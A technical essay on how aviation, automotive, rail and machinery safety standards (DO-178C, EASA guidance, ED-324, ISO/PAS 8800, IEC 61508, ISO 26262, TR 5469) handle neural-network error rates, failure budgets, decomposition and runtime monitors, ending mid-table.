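The probability that the program is free of faults is p, and the probability that it fails on a demand if it has faults is q. If an assessor is 99% sure that a shutdown program is free of faults and thinks that a faulty one would fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability of failure on a demand is (1 − p) × q = 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵.

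A program that fails independently on one demand in 100,000 has the same failure probability on a single demand as the program that is 99% likely to be perfect, but it is much less likely to survive a long life without failure. Its chance of surviving a million demands is about one in 22,000. The program that is 99% likely to be perfect has at least a 99% chance, because a perfect program never fails. This makes the idea of probable perfection attractive for systems with long lives, and for two-channel systems in which one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. The idea also offers an explanation of why rigour should improve safety, which the rigour-only view otherwise lacks.

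This account doesn't apply to a neural network with a known error rate. If a detector has a measured miss rate of 2% per image, the probability p that it is perfect is zero, and the formula reduces to q, the miss rate. Better data and longer training can lower q, but p stays at zero as long as any errors remain.

DO-178C can apply to the program that runs the network as it does to any other software. That program multiplies matrices, moves numbers in and out of memory and meets deadlines. It may well be free of errors, but the network would still have its 2% miss rate.

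### What aviation and car guidance asks of developers

Some established methods lose their meaning when engineers apply them to a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give test coverage as an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every neuron helps process every input, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage. The horn needed one, two and three tests at levels C, B and A, but for a network one test can meet the coverage requirement at all three levels.

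EASA's replacement is called learning assurance. It covers the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required on unseen data. EASA asks developers to specify and check the quality of their data. They must also test the network on independent data, put a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs, and show that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. EASA (2026) wants this effort to be proportionate to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system.

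Requirements are graded by assurance level, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning in items at the two highest, design assurance levels A and B. EASA also makes no allowance for a network that is only a small part of a larger system.

The joint aviation standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324, has a similar limit. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only at levels up to C. Within those limits, a failure's effect on safety determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

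One slide in the presentation takes the rigour-only view that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance". These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the network makes no more errors than its requirement permits. A detector could then be correct and still miss one aircraft in a hundred, whereas a correct program in ordinary software gives the right output every time.

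The FAA objects instead that the draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the model that ends up in the aircraft. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the model itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This expectation is hard to reconcile with the view that software has no error rate to report.

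The FAA has already agreed on how to approve one application, a small level D network that Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, built to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can use that algorithm as a reference by running it on the same inputs and comparing the answers. A camera system has no such reference, so developers have to rely on people to label its images.

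None of the European material on machine learning was final in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December, after the committee had aimed for June, and some of the supporting reports are due in mid-2027. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026. The third issue extends the guidance to more autonomous systems and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, and comments closed on 12 August. EASA also proposed formal specifications in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency describes these as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", so the limit on criticality seems likely to stay for some time.

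ISO/PAS 8800, published for carmakers in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI system from those of the vehicle, treat the data as part of the design, and argue, with evidence, that the system meets the requirements. The specification relies mainly on this argument and much less on tables of methods for each ASIL like those in part 6 of ISO 26262. An ASIL D requirement needs a more convincing argument than an ASIL A one, but carmakers and their assessors have to judge how much more convincing.

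### A detector for other aircraft

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, made the most detailed attempt to apply graded rigour to a particular network in a joint project that ended in 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera system for detecting other aircraft in the sky. A network marks possible aircraft in each image, and conventional tracking software links the marks from one image to the next.

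Some developers would give such a network a low level and add a simple, trustworthy monitor that takes over when something goes wrong. Cima and colleagues doubt that this works as a general solution. The monitor needs a safe state to switch to, and stopping on a runway is not always safe. It also has to detect aircraft itself to catch the ones the network misses, which makes it about as complex as the network. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, not make them less frequent. They conclude that the network, the tracking software and a detector for unfamiliar images should together have a high assurance level, and that adding a monitor can't lower it.

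Their hazard assessment classes a failure without warning, while another aircraft is on a collision course, as hazardous if the system only advises a pilot and catastrophic if the aircraft flies itself. In aviation's usual scheme, these conditions lead to levels B and A respectively. EASA's initial limit and the first issue of ED-324 both go no higher than level C, so even the advisory version would be excluded unless an independent means of avoiding traffic justified a lower level.

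Cima and colleagues do not treat a high level as a substitute for an error rate. They compare the network to a sensor, which always has some noise, and give its guarantee in this form:

average error in use < error measured in development + margin for unseen data

The margin shrinks as the data grows, but the right-hand side never reaches zero. The guarantee is also only an average over all the conditions the network was designed for. A detector could satisfy it while doing badly against low sun, if it did well enough elsewhere. Developers therefore have to check such conditions separately. In their safety analysis, Cima and colleagues assume the network's failure rates are known and use them to analyse the tracking software. Someone who held strictly to the rigour-only view would refuse to do this.

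### Errors that survive rigorous training

Two examples from the same project show the limits of good development methods. In one, the network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters, a systematic fault that developers can remedy by adding images of cones to the training data and testing again. In the other, a distant helicopter takes up a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, and no training procedure can recover information that the camera did not record. Developers can buy a better camera or reduce the system's specified detection range, but at any given range and resolution some aircraft will remain too faint to find.

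Rigour still matters because it determines whether anyone should believe the measured error rate. Suppose that 30% of the test images are near-copies of training images, and that the network gets all of these right but misses 4% of the aircraft in the rest. The measured miss rate is 2.8%, but the rate on new images is 4%. Rules that keep training and test data apart prevent this mistake. Label checks and comparisons between the network in the laboratory and the one on board catch others. The defenders of rigour are right to insist on this kind of work, because a failure rate measured without it is of little use.

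Experiments on networks might also help settle the old dispute about whether stricter methods produce safer software. A typical program fails too rarely for a comparison to show much, but networks make errors often enough for their error rates to be compared. A laboratory could develop the same detector several times under level D objectives and several times under level C objectives, then compare how many aircraft each group misses.

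A software level doesn't set how many errors to accept. Two teams could meet every objective for the same level with detectors that miss 2% and 0.5% of aircraft. The draft standard leaves the threshold to system-level requirements, which depend on how often a miss would do harm. Suppose the advisory traffic detector meets an aircraft on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours (an invented figure). The limit for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so the system may miss at most one such aircraft in 1,000. A team that has followed every prescribed method could still have a detector that misses one in 200, five times the limit, and would have to measure the failure rate to find out.

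## The view that a learned component's errors belong in the failure budget

Engineers divide a function's failure budget among its sensors, logic units, and valves or brakes, and some would give a learned component a share too. A team that has measured how often its detector misses something can enter that rate in the safety calculation, as it would the failure rate of a relay. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) sets out the reasons for this approach. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling equipment, and Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses the safety of such equipment.

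Braband and Schäbe derive the SIL from the hazard in the usual way and change only how an assessor checks that the component meets it. They argue that training fits a function to a sample of data, much as a statistician fits a line to points. Another sample would have produced a slightly different function, and either function will get some new inputs wrong. Unlike conventional software, a learned component is predictable only statistically, so they count its errors against the allowance for random failures.

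A table in IEC 61508 advises against artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe think this entry is about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, which would make them unpredictable. On their reading, it doesn't rule out a network that performs the control function from the start, because that network is part of the design. The entry also contains no guidance for assessors on how to approve such a network.

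### What the statistics require

Braband and Schäbe start from four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have nearly the same averages, spreads and best-fitting straight line, but look very different on a graph. One is an ordinary scatter around the line. Another follows a curve, so a straight line is wrong however much data there is. In the third, one stray point tilts the line. In the last, all points but one have the same horizontal position, so the remaining point alone fixes the slope.

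They draw four requirements from this. The model must be able to represent the true relationship, the training data must be representative of what the system will encounter, developers must be able to detect outliers, and developers must know how good the fit is. For a safety function, the last requirement means knowing the probability of a dangerous error.

Neural networks do well on the first requirement in theory. A theorem guarantees that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But someone still has to justify the assumption that a continuous function separates the classes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. Representative data is harder to obtain. Every copy of the system has to work in surroundings similar to those of the training data, and Braband and Schäbe suggest that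 operators may need rules about where they can use it.

Counting errors is not enough to establish the error probability, because some errors matter more than others. A single misclassified training example can also mean the network gets a region of similar inputs wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore want either a perfect result on the training data or a reliable calculation of the error probability.

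### A classifier that uses one number

Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. To connect it with the train, suppose that "left" means an obstacle and "right" means clear track. Readings for each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and spread σ. The classifier reports an obstacle if the reading is at or below a threshold z, and can make two errors:

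chance of missing an obstacle: α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

chance of a false alarm: β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Braband and Schäbe leave the means and spreads as symbols, so these figures are invented. Readings have mean 0 for obstacles and mean 5 for clear track, with a spread of 1 for both. With the threshold halfway, at 2.5, the classifier misses 0.62% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 0.62% of clear track.

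A SIL 1 function with rare demands may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget, 0.05, to the hardware and half to the learned component. A miss rate of 0.0062 is far below 0.05, but it was calculated as if the engineers knew the true means and spreads, which in practice they estimate from a sample.

Braband and Schäbe therefore replace the estimates with pessimistic bounds. Each bound has a small probability γ of being too optimistic. Two of them affect missed obstacles, one for the mean and one for the spread, so they add 2γ to the error probability. This amounts to assuming that the classifier misses every obstacle whenever a bound is wrong. They divide the learned component's share as follows:

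0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

With 100 examples of each class, the bounds for obstacles are about 0.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the spread. The miss rate rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, and adding 2γ gives 5.3%, slightly over budget. Moving the threshold to 2.56 brings the total back within budget but causes a few more false alarms.

Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4, which allows one failure in 10,000 demands, as an exercise for the reader. With the same even split between hardware and learned component, the results are:

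| Target | Share for the learned component | Threshold and false alarms if means and spreads are known | Threshold and false alarms with 100 examples of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.05 | 1.64, 0.04% | 2.56, 0.7% |
| SIL 4 | 0.00005 | 3.89, 13% | 6.1, 87% |

At SIL 4, a classifier based on 100 examples would meet its safety target by stopping the train on 87% of clear track. With 10,000 examples of each class, the false alarm rate would fall to about 22%.

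Even these results depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. A hundred examples contain almost no direct evidence about events with a probability of 0.00005, so the estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve. If the obstacle readings had the same spread but somewhat heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom), the SIL 4 threshold of 3.89 would miss one obstacle in 500, forty times the allowed share. A sample of 100 might well not reveal the difference. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because nobody can take the true model for granted.

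They end with a research challenge about a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes and generated by an unknown process. The challenge is to state the assumptions under which a classifier for these points could meet a given SIL, and to explain how those assumptions could be checked in practice. They argue that if nobody can do this for two dimensions, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unsuitable for safety functions.

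In a 2021 competition, Siemens Mobility set students a version of the problem with a target of at most one dangerous misclassification in 1,000. The conditions were favourable, with correct labels, an unchanging distribution and perfectly separable classes. None of the 32 entries gave a theoretical argument that met the target, and in more than half the cases the classifier did worse on new data than its team had predicted. This is a poor result for the budget view, because the target was only as strict as the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for rare demands. However, the evidence comes from student teams in one competition, and a few of their classifiers did reach the target in practice or come close.

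Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, divide the safety case into two parts. The first covers the hardware and the program that runs the network, and should cause little difficulty. The second, harder part is showing that the network's wrong decisions stay within its share of the failure rate. They expect tests or service experience to be enough only at low levels such as SIL 1. Higher levels need a mathematical model of how the data arises, which is more realistic for sensor readings governed by known physics than for arbitrary images.

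### From an hourly limit to an error per demand

The left-or-right example uses the probability of failure on demand. Functions in frequent use have an hourly limit, and a method for safety sensors converts that limit into an allowed error probability. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take it from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machinery:

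P > 1 − L / D

P is the probability that the sensor's output is within the safe range, L is the highest allowed rate of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. Multiplying D by the chance of a dangerous output at each demand, 1 − P, gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which must stay below L.

For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara quote a minimum of 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, this corresponds to four demands an hour. Suppose a network estimates a worker's distance from a robot, and the worker comes close four times an hour. The network may give a dangerously wrong estimate at most once in 40 million approaches. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm and only overestimates are dangerous, the robot needs a safety margin of about 27 cm.

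If workers came close 40 times an hour, the allowed probability would be ten times smaller, but the margin would grow only to about 29 cm. The increase is this small only because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. A network that mistakes a worker for part of the background can be wrong by metres. If that happened on one approach in a million, the failure rate would be 40 times the limit, and a slightly wider margin wouldn't help.

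Morikawa and Matsubara compare this method with four others and rate it among the easiest and cheapest. They also note that the specification is not widely used and that each industry still has to discuss whether it suits machine learning.

### The German proposal for an AI failure rate

Henrik Putzer, of the research institute fortiss, proposed in 2019 to give AI its own failure rate, λAI, by analogy with λ, the failure rate of hardware. Engineers could then have entered this rate for the learned component directly in the failure budget. But Braband and Schäbe found no precise definition of λAI in 2020, and still found none in 2022.

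Putzer also co-chaired the group that wrote VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a rule from the German electrical engineering association VDE for developing autonomous systems. Putzer and Wozniak explain the thinking behind the rule in an October 2020 white paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*. They treat AI as a third technology beside hardware and software, with its own development process. The paper does not mention λAI. Instead, developers deliver each AI element with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", which reflects the methods and measurements behind it. The paper leaves the indicator's exact definition to later papers.

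The rule is still current. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025) is the July 2025 edition of the part on developing individual technologies. But the white paper's indicator expresses confidence in an element, and an engineer can't add that confidence to a hardware failure rate without a way to convert it.

### Whether learned errors are random

A relay that sticks on one train doesn't make the relays on other trains more likely to stick, and a technician can fit an identical replacement. But if a detector misses a moss-covered boulder, every train with the same network is likely to miss it under the same conditions, and a fresh copy of the network won't help. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), who work for Siemens, as Braband does, accordingly describe AI in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* as bringing "new sources of systematic failures".

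Braband and Schäbe concede in their 2022 article that such repeatable errors could count as systematic faults. They ask whether an operator may run a safety system that is known to fail on certain inputs. The operator could exclude those inputs and everything near them, or require error-free validation. But errors could appear later in trials or in service, so Braband and Schäbe conclude that railways will probably have to tolerate some rate of wrong decisions.

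The best argument for assigning a failure rate to a learned component is still that its inputs arrive at random. If one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector always misses, the chance of missing the next obstacle is one in 1,000, the same as if the detector itself failed at random. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the weaker argument that all machine-learning models are random by nature, but that doesn't fit a network that has stopped learning.

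This defence works for adding up a failure budget, because the expected number of accidents is the sum of the contributions from all causes, even if some accidents come in clusters. A detector that causes no accidents for nineteen years and then ten in one stormy winter has the same average as one that causes an accident every two years. Both count equally in the budget, although a regulator might treat them differently.

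Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, want carmakers to measure the reliability of a pedestrian detector much as they measure the reliability of hardware. They take a detector with a score of 90.2%, treat the score as its chance of being right, and calculate that a two-out-of-three vote over three images raises this to 97.3%. The calculation requires independent errors. If a condition that causes an error in one image, such as a pedestrian's dark clothes, always causes the same error in the other two, the figure stays at 90.2%. Si and colleagues also warn against using a network's confidence score for its own output, because it does not match the real probability of being right.

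Whether these errors are called systematic or random matters less than these limits on the arithmetic. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, avoids the choice by listing "output insufficiencies" separately from both systematic errors and random hardware errors. An engineer can assign a rate to such errors without assuming that they result from wear, provided that the rate is estimated on inputs like those in service.

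### Support for the view in 2025 and 2026

Pai defends the budget view in aviation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) applies it to image classifiers in general and concludes that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car that may fail only once in 10⁹.

Some of the view's clearest supporters work in rail, including Braband and Schäbe. Gleirscher and colleagues also counted classification errors towards the hourly limit for their freight train. The earlier ATO-RISK project took SIL 3 as the strictest level that obstacle detection would need and described conditions in which a lower level might be enough. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that later work by Braband and others set objectives for selected driving functions, ranging from SIL 1 to, exceptionally, SIL 3.

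They also report that safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. This is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and is far easier to test than one failure in ten million hours. Zeller and Schnitzer describe a safety case that goes beyond this number and is built on a list of AI-specific concerns, such as biased data or poor robustness, with evidence that developers have dealt with each. The project could not show that it had dealt with several of these concerns, including unreliability in rare situations and the gap between synthetic and real images. In slides from February 2025, the project acknowledged that the standards contain no generally accepted "recipe" for AI that has to fulfil a SIL (safe.trAIn, 2025).

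Others in the industry use the numbers without adopting the method. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, for example, propose better robustness, explanations and operating boundaries rather than a share of the budget. Thomas and Conrad expect a learned component to reach only a low integrity level on its own, and they rely on the rest of the system to reach a higher one. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025), a study for the International Union of Railways, goes further and describes an obstacle detector whose every answer must pass an independent safety controller.

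## The view that the surrounding architecture should carry the integrity rating

Some engineers would model every safety function that has a learned component on CLEARSY's design, so that simpler parts, verifiable by conventional methods, carry the integrity level that the hazard requires. As long as those parts work, a mistake by the network causes an unnecessary stop and hurts nobody. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, if a sufficiently independent monitor guards the learned component, developers can treat the component as not safety-related, and the monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL that the component would otherwise have had.

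### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 seems to push designers toward this approach. Table A.2 in its software part grades techniques for designing a program's architecture at each SIL, including artificial intelligence for fault correction. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the standard neither recommends this technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. From SIL 2 to SIL 4, the entry is "not recommended". A developer may still use the technique at these levels after explaining why and getting the assessor's agreement.

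Engineers disagree about what the row covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as advising against AI in any safety function at SIL 2 or above. Its reasons are that AI makes it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, behaves predictably and can be tested. It adds that the standards derived from IEC 61508 for railways, process plants and machinery are just as rigid, and that ISO 26262 allows AI only because it doesn't mention it. Braband and Schäbe, as described above, think the row applies only to systems that correct their own faults.

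The wording favours Braband and Schäbe's narrow reading. Another part of IEC 61508 describes the technique as AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, and adds that its rules might come directly from the specification. This sounds like older rule-based expert systems, so the row is weak evidence for or against neural networks. But the narrow reading removes only one obstacle, and the difficulties on the other side's list remain. The IET, a British engineering institution, writes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI methods differ so much from those in the standards.

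The narrow reading no longer helps on the railways, because the 2023 software standard EN 50716 has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general. In a draft amendment circulated in April 2026 and reproduced in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, the European committee explains that the entry concerns software that runs in service and does not directly apply to tools for writing or testing code. The committee considers methods for verifying machine learning too immature to relax the rules. A signalling company could therefore use a language model to draft test cases, but the amendment would not make it easier to approve a neural network that detects obstacles.

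### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

Carmakers have a formal procedure for moving integrity from one part to another. In decomposition, designers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to different elements, usually at lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the splits that ISO 26262 permits:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
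|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. The letter in brackets is the original level, so B(D) means an element developed to ASIL B that serves an ASIL D requirement. Engineers need to know the original level because some duties stay at it. They must integrate the two B(D) elements by ASIL D methods, and the limit of 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour still applies to the pair.

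*A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) sets out two conditions that a valid split must meet. The elements must be sufficiently independent, so that no single cause disables both and a failure of one does not spread to the other. Each element must also be able to fulfill the original requirement alone. Two cameras that each watch half of the road fail the second condition, even if they are independent.

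For a learned component, the attractive split is D(D) + QM(D), with the network at QM. In the earlier emergency-brake example, hard braking for no reason was an ASIL D hazard. Designers could put a limiter between the network and the brakes so that each automatic intervention reduces speed by only a few kilometres per hour. Drivers behind could cope with that whatever the network outputs, so the limiter meets the requirement by itself. It also weakens genuine emergency stops, but missed obstacles created no safety requirement in that example.

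### Monitors, fallback channels and limits

The simplest protective design is a monitor that compares the learned component's output, or the motion of the machine, with a rule. If the machine breaks the rule, the monitor puts it into a safe state, in which it can't hurt anyone, for example by cutting the power to a saw. The machine has to reach that state before the harm occurs, so designers add up the time to detect the problem and the time to reach the safe state. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also has the monitor detect when the component is operating outside its intended environment. Morikawa and Matsubara require engineers to search systematically for faults that could disable the monitor and the component together.

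A car on a motorway has no power switch that makes it safe, because someone or something has to steer while it slows down. Designers then add a second way of driving:

1. The main channel, which may be learned and complicated, proposes a path and a speed.
2. A checker tests the proposal against rules such as a minimum distance to the car ahead.
3. If the proposal passes, the car follows it.
4. If it fails, or arrives too late, a switch passes control to a fallback channel that only has to stop the car safely.

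The main channel can have a low rating. The checker needs a high one because a broken checker might approve everything. The switch and the fallback also need high ratings because the car has nothing else to rely on after a rejection.

A limiter restricts how much damage an output can do, without checking whether the output is right. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), written by BMW engineers and co-authors, gives the example of lane keeping with a driver at the wheel. A sudden, violent steering movement would overpower the driver, so preventing it is an ASIL D requirement. According to the paper, a cap on steering force achieves this without complex perception. The driver can usually correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so that hazard is rated QM. The carmaker might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate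 that rate in road tests.

Railways have long used a limiter of this kind. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the automatic train protection system controls the permitted speed at SIL 4. A learned program that saves energy by choosing when to accelerate could run beneath such a system without a rating for overspeed, because the protection system would brake the train if the program let it go too fast. However, the protection system works from the speed limit and the signals, so it can't detect a tree on the line.

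### A learned planner behind a braking check

A driverless truck on a factory floor shows how much this approach can achieve. The figures are invented. A neural network plans the truck's path and speed, up to 5 metres per second, and the hazard assessment requires SIL 2 for not running into people. The designers leave the planner unrated. They add a laser scanner, a short program and a brake, all developed to SIL 2. The program continually calculates how much room the truck needs to stop:

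stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner, program and brake, and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 metres, the truck needs 2.5 + 5 + 0.5 = 8 metres at full speed. If the scanner detects anything closer than that in the truck's path, the program cuts the motor and brakes. At 2 m/s the required distance falls to 2.3 metres, so the planner can pass close to people by slowing down.

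Suppose that once every ten hours the planner drives toward a person without slowing, and that the check on it, made up of the scanner, computer and brake, fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A collision requires both a planning error and a failed check. Even a planner that made mistakes constantly could not hit people more often than the check fails, which is once in five million hours. The safety claim can therefore be made without knowing the planner's error rate. Retraining the planner until it errs once in 1,000 hours would prevent 99 of every 100 emergency stops but would hardly change the safety claim.

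The claim depends on the scanner's beam hitting the person and the person being in the path early enough for the truck to stop. The scanner works without learned perception because it doesn't have to recognise people. Anything that reflects the beam counts as an obstacle, and a factory can keep the floor clear of harmless objects. Light barriers, which *AI at work* mentions as a classic protection for machines with AI, have the same advantage.

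### A robot arm for Hitachi

The research institute Fraunhofer IKS designed a protective architecture for a learned robot controller at the Japanese company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026) describes the test case, in which a simulated arm carries a block to a target while a worker enters the shared space in various ways. The arm's planner had learned to move by trial and error, which guarantees nothing about its outputs. The institute's engineers started from a general list of AI risks, worked out how each could affect the arm, and surrounded the planner with measures that protect, monitor and check it while it runs.

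They then simulated 10,000 scenarios and counted how often the arm stayed safe and how often it completed the task. Each protective measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked best. The protection sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished the task safely without it, so the arm completed fewer tasks, but the institute judged the loss of productivity acceptable.

The experiment is good evidence that the measures complement each other, but it doesn't establish an integrity level. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 end badly. In a real factory, the rating would also depend on the sensor that locates the worker.

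### When the checker has to see

The factory truck needs eight metres of clear floor. A car at 120 km/h needs about 86 metres to stop, if its brakes respond in half a second and slow it by 8 m/s². A freight train at the same speed, slowing by 0.5 m/s², needs 1.1 kilometres. A checker that braked for every reflection at such distances would stop for road signs, bridges and traffic in the next lane. To avoid this, it has to find the lane and distinguish a stopped car from a sign, which developers normally use neural networks to do. A learned component, now in the checker, then has to meet the high integrity level again.

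Cima and colleagues raised the same objection for cameras that look for aircraft, and *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) lists the feasibility of the monitor among the main design challenges. Monitors in cars range from a comparison of two distance sensors to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of equations for keeping a safe distance. A programmer can verify the equations by conventional methods, but their inputs include the other car's position and speed, which come from perception.

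A monitor can check the network's output for inconsistencies instead of perceiving the scene itself. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Once the network had classified something within 30 metres as a pedestrian, their rule required it to keep detecting it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these. In one case, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 images, which the monitor flagged because the network had detected the pedestrian just before.

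The monitor missed 2 of the 31 failures, or 6.5%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 21%, which is too high even for SIL 1. In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor could apply this rule in a simulator, where the software has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but on a road it would need its own pedestrian detector.

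### BMW's three imperfect channels

BMW faced this difficulty with its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Werling and colleagues describe a simplified version of the design. A main channel combines all the sensors and drives comfortably. Three safety channels back it up, one each for camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar. In each, a neural network tracks other vehicles and a simple program checks the distance to them. If at least two of the three channels request an emergency stop, the car brakes.

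The main channel carries no safety-critical load, as this view intends. The three safety channels do, and Werling and colleagues illustrate how much with rounded, partly unrealistic numbers. A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane about once in 50 hours of operation. If the car doesn't react, it crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. The company allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a small share of a total limit that it derives from human driving. The system may therefore fail in this fraction of encounters:

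10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is one encounter in two million, and no single sensor channel comes close to demonstrating it. With three channels, the demand on each is much lower. If each misses a fraction p of the vehicles, independently of the others, at least two miss the same vehicle about 3p² of the time, so each may miss about one vehicle in 2,450. This figure can change a great deal depending on how independent the channels are.

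The hazard is rated ASIL B, and Werling and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 forbids developing the redundant channels to ASIL A. Under the second condition for decomposition, each channel must fulfil the requirement to avoid a collision by itself, and a channel that sometimes misses a vehicle doesn't. Each channel therefore kept its full rating, although the design prevents a fault in any one of them from affecting how the car reacts. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard.

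The condition suits parts that always do their job unless they are broken. For example, either of two relays in series can cut the power if it is intact. A camera channel, however, can miss a vehicle when nothing is broken, and the condition makes no allowance for parts that succeed only most of the time. Applied strictly, it rules out a lower integrity level for every camera, lidar and radar channel, whether or not it uses a neural network. The strict result has some merit, because careless development of the channels would undermine the measured miss rates that the calculation uses.

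The meaning of a full rating is less clear for the networks inside the channels. BMW's framework applies ISO 26262 to hardware and ordinary software, but for machine learning it uses ISO/PAS 8800, whose methods don't vary with the integrity level. ASIL B therefore seems to govern mainly the code and hardware around a network and to give developers little guidance on how to train it.

Some researchers want to move decomposition inside the network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate encoders for different sensors, so that if one sensor degrades, the others keep supplying information. An encoder is the part of a network that turns raw data into an internal representation. The paper compares these encoders to the independent elements in ISO 26262 but leaves verifying their independence to future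 work. The implementation it describes projects lidar measurements onto the camera image and processes both with a single transformer network, so an error in that network could affect both sensors' data at once.

### Classing AI by technology and use

The international standards bodies have begun to write rules for learned components in safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI first by technology:

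| Technology class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the component with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them |
| III | No known set of methods achieves those properties |

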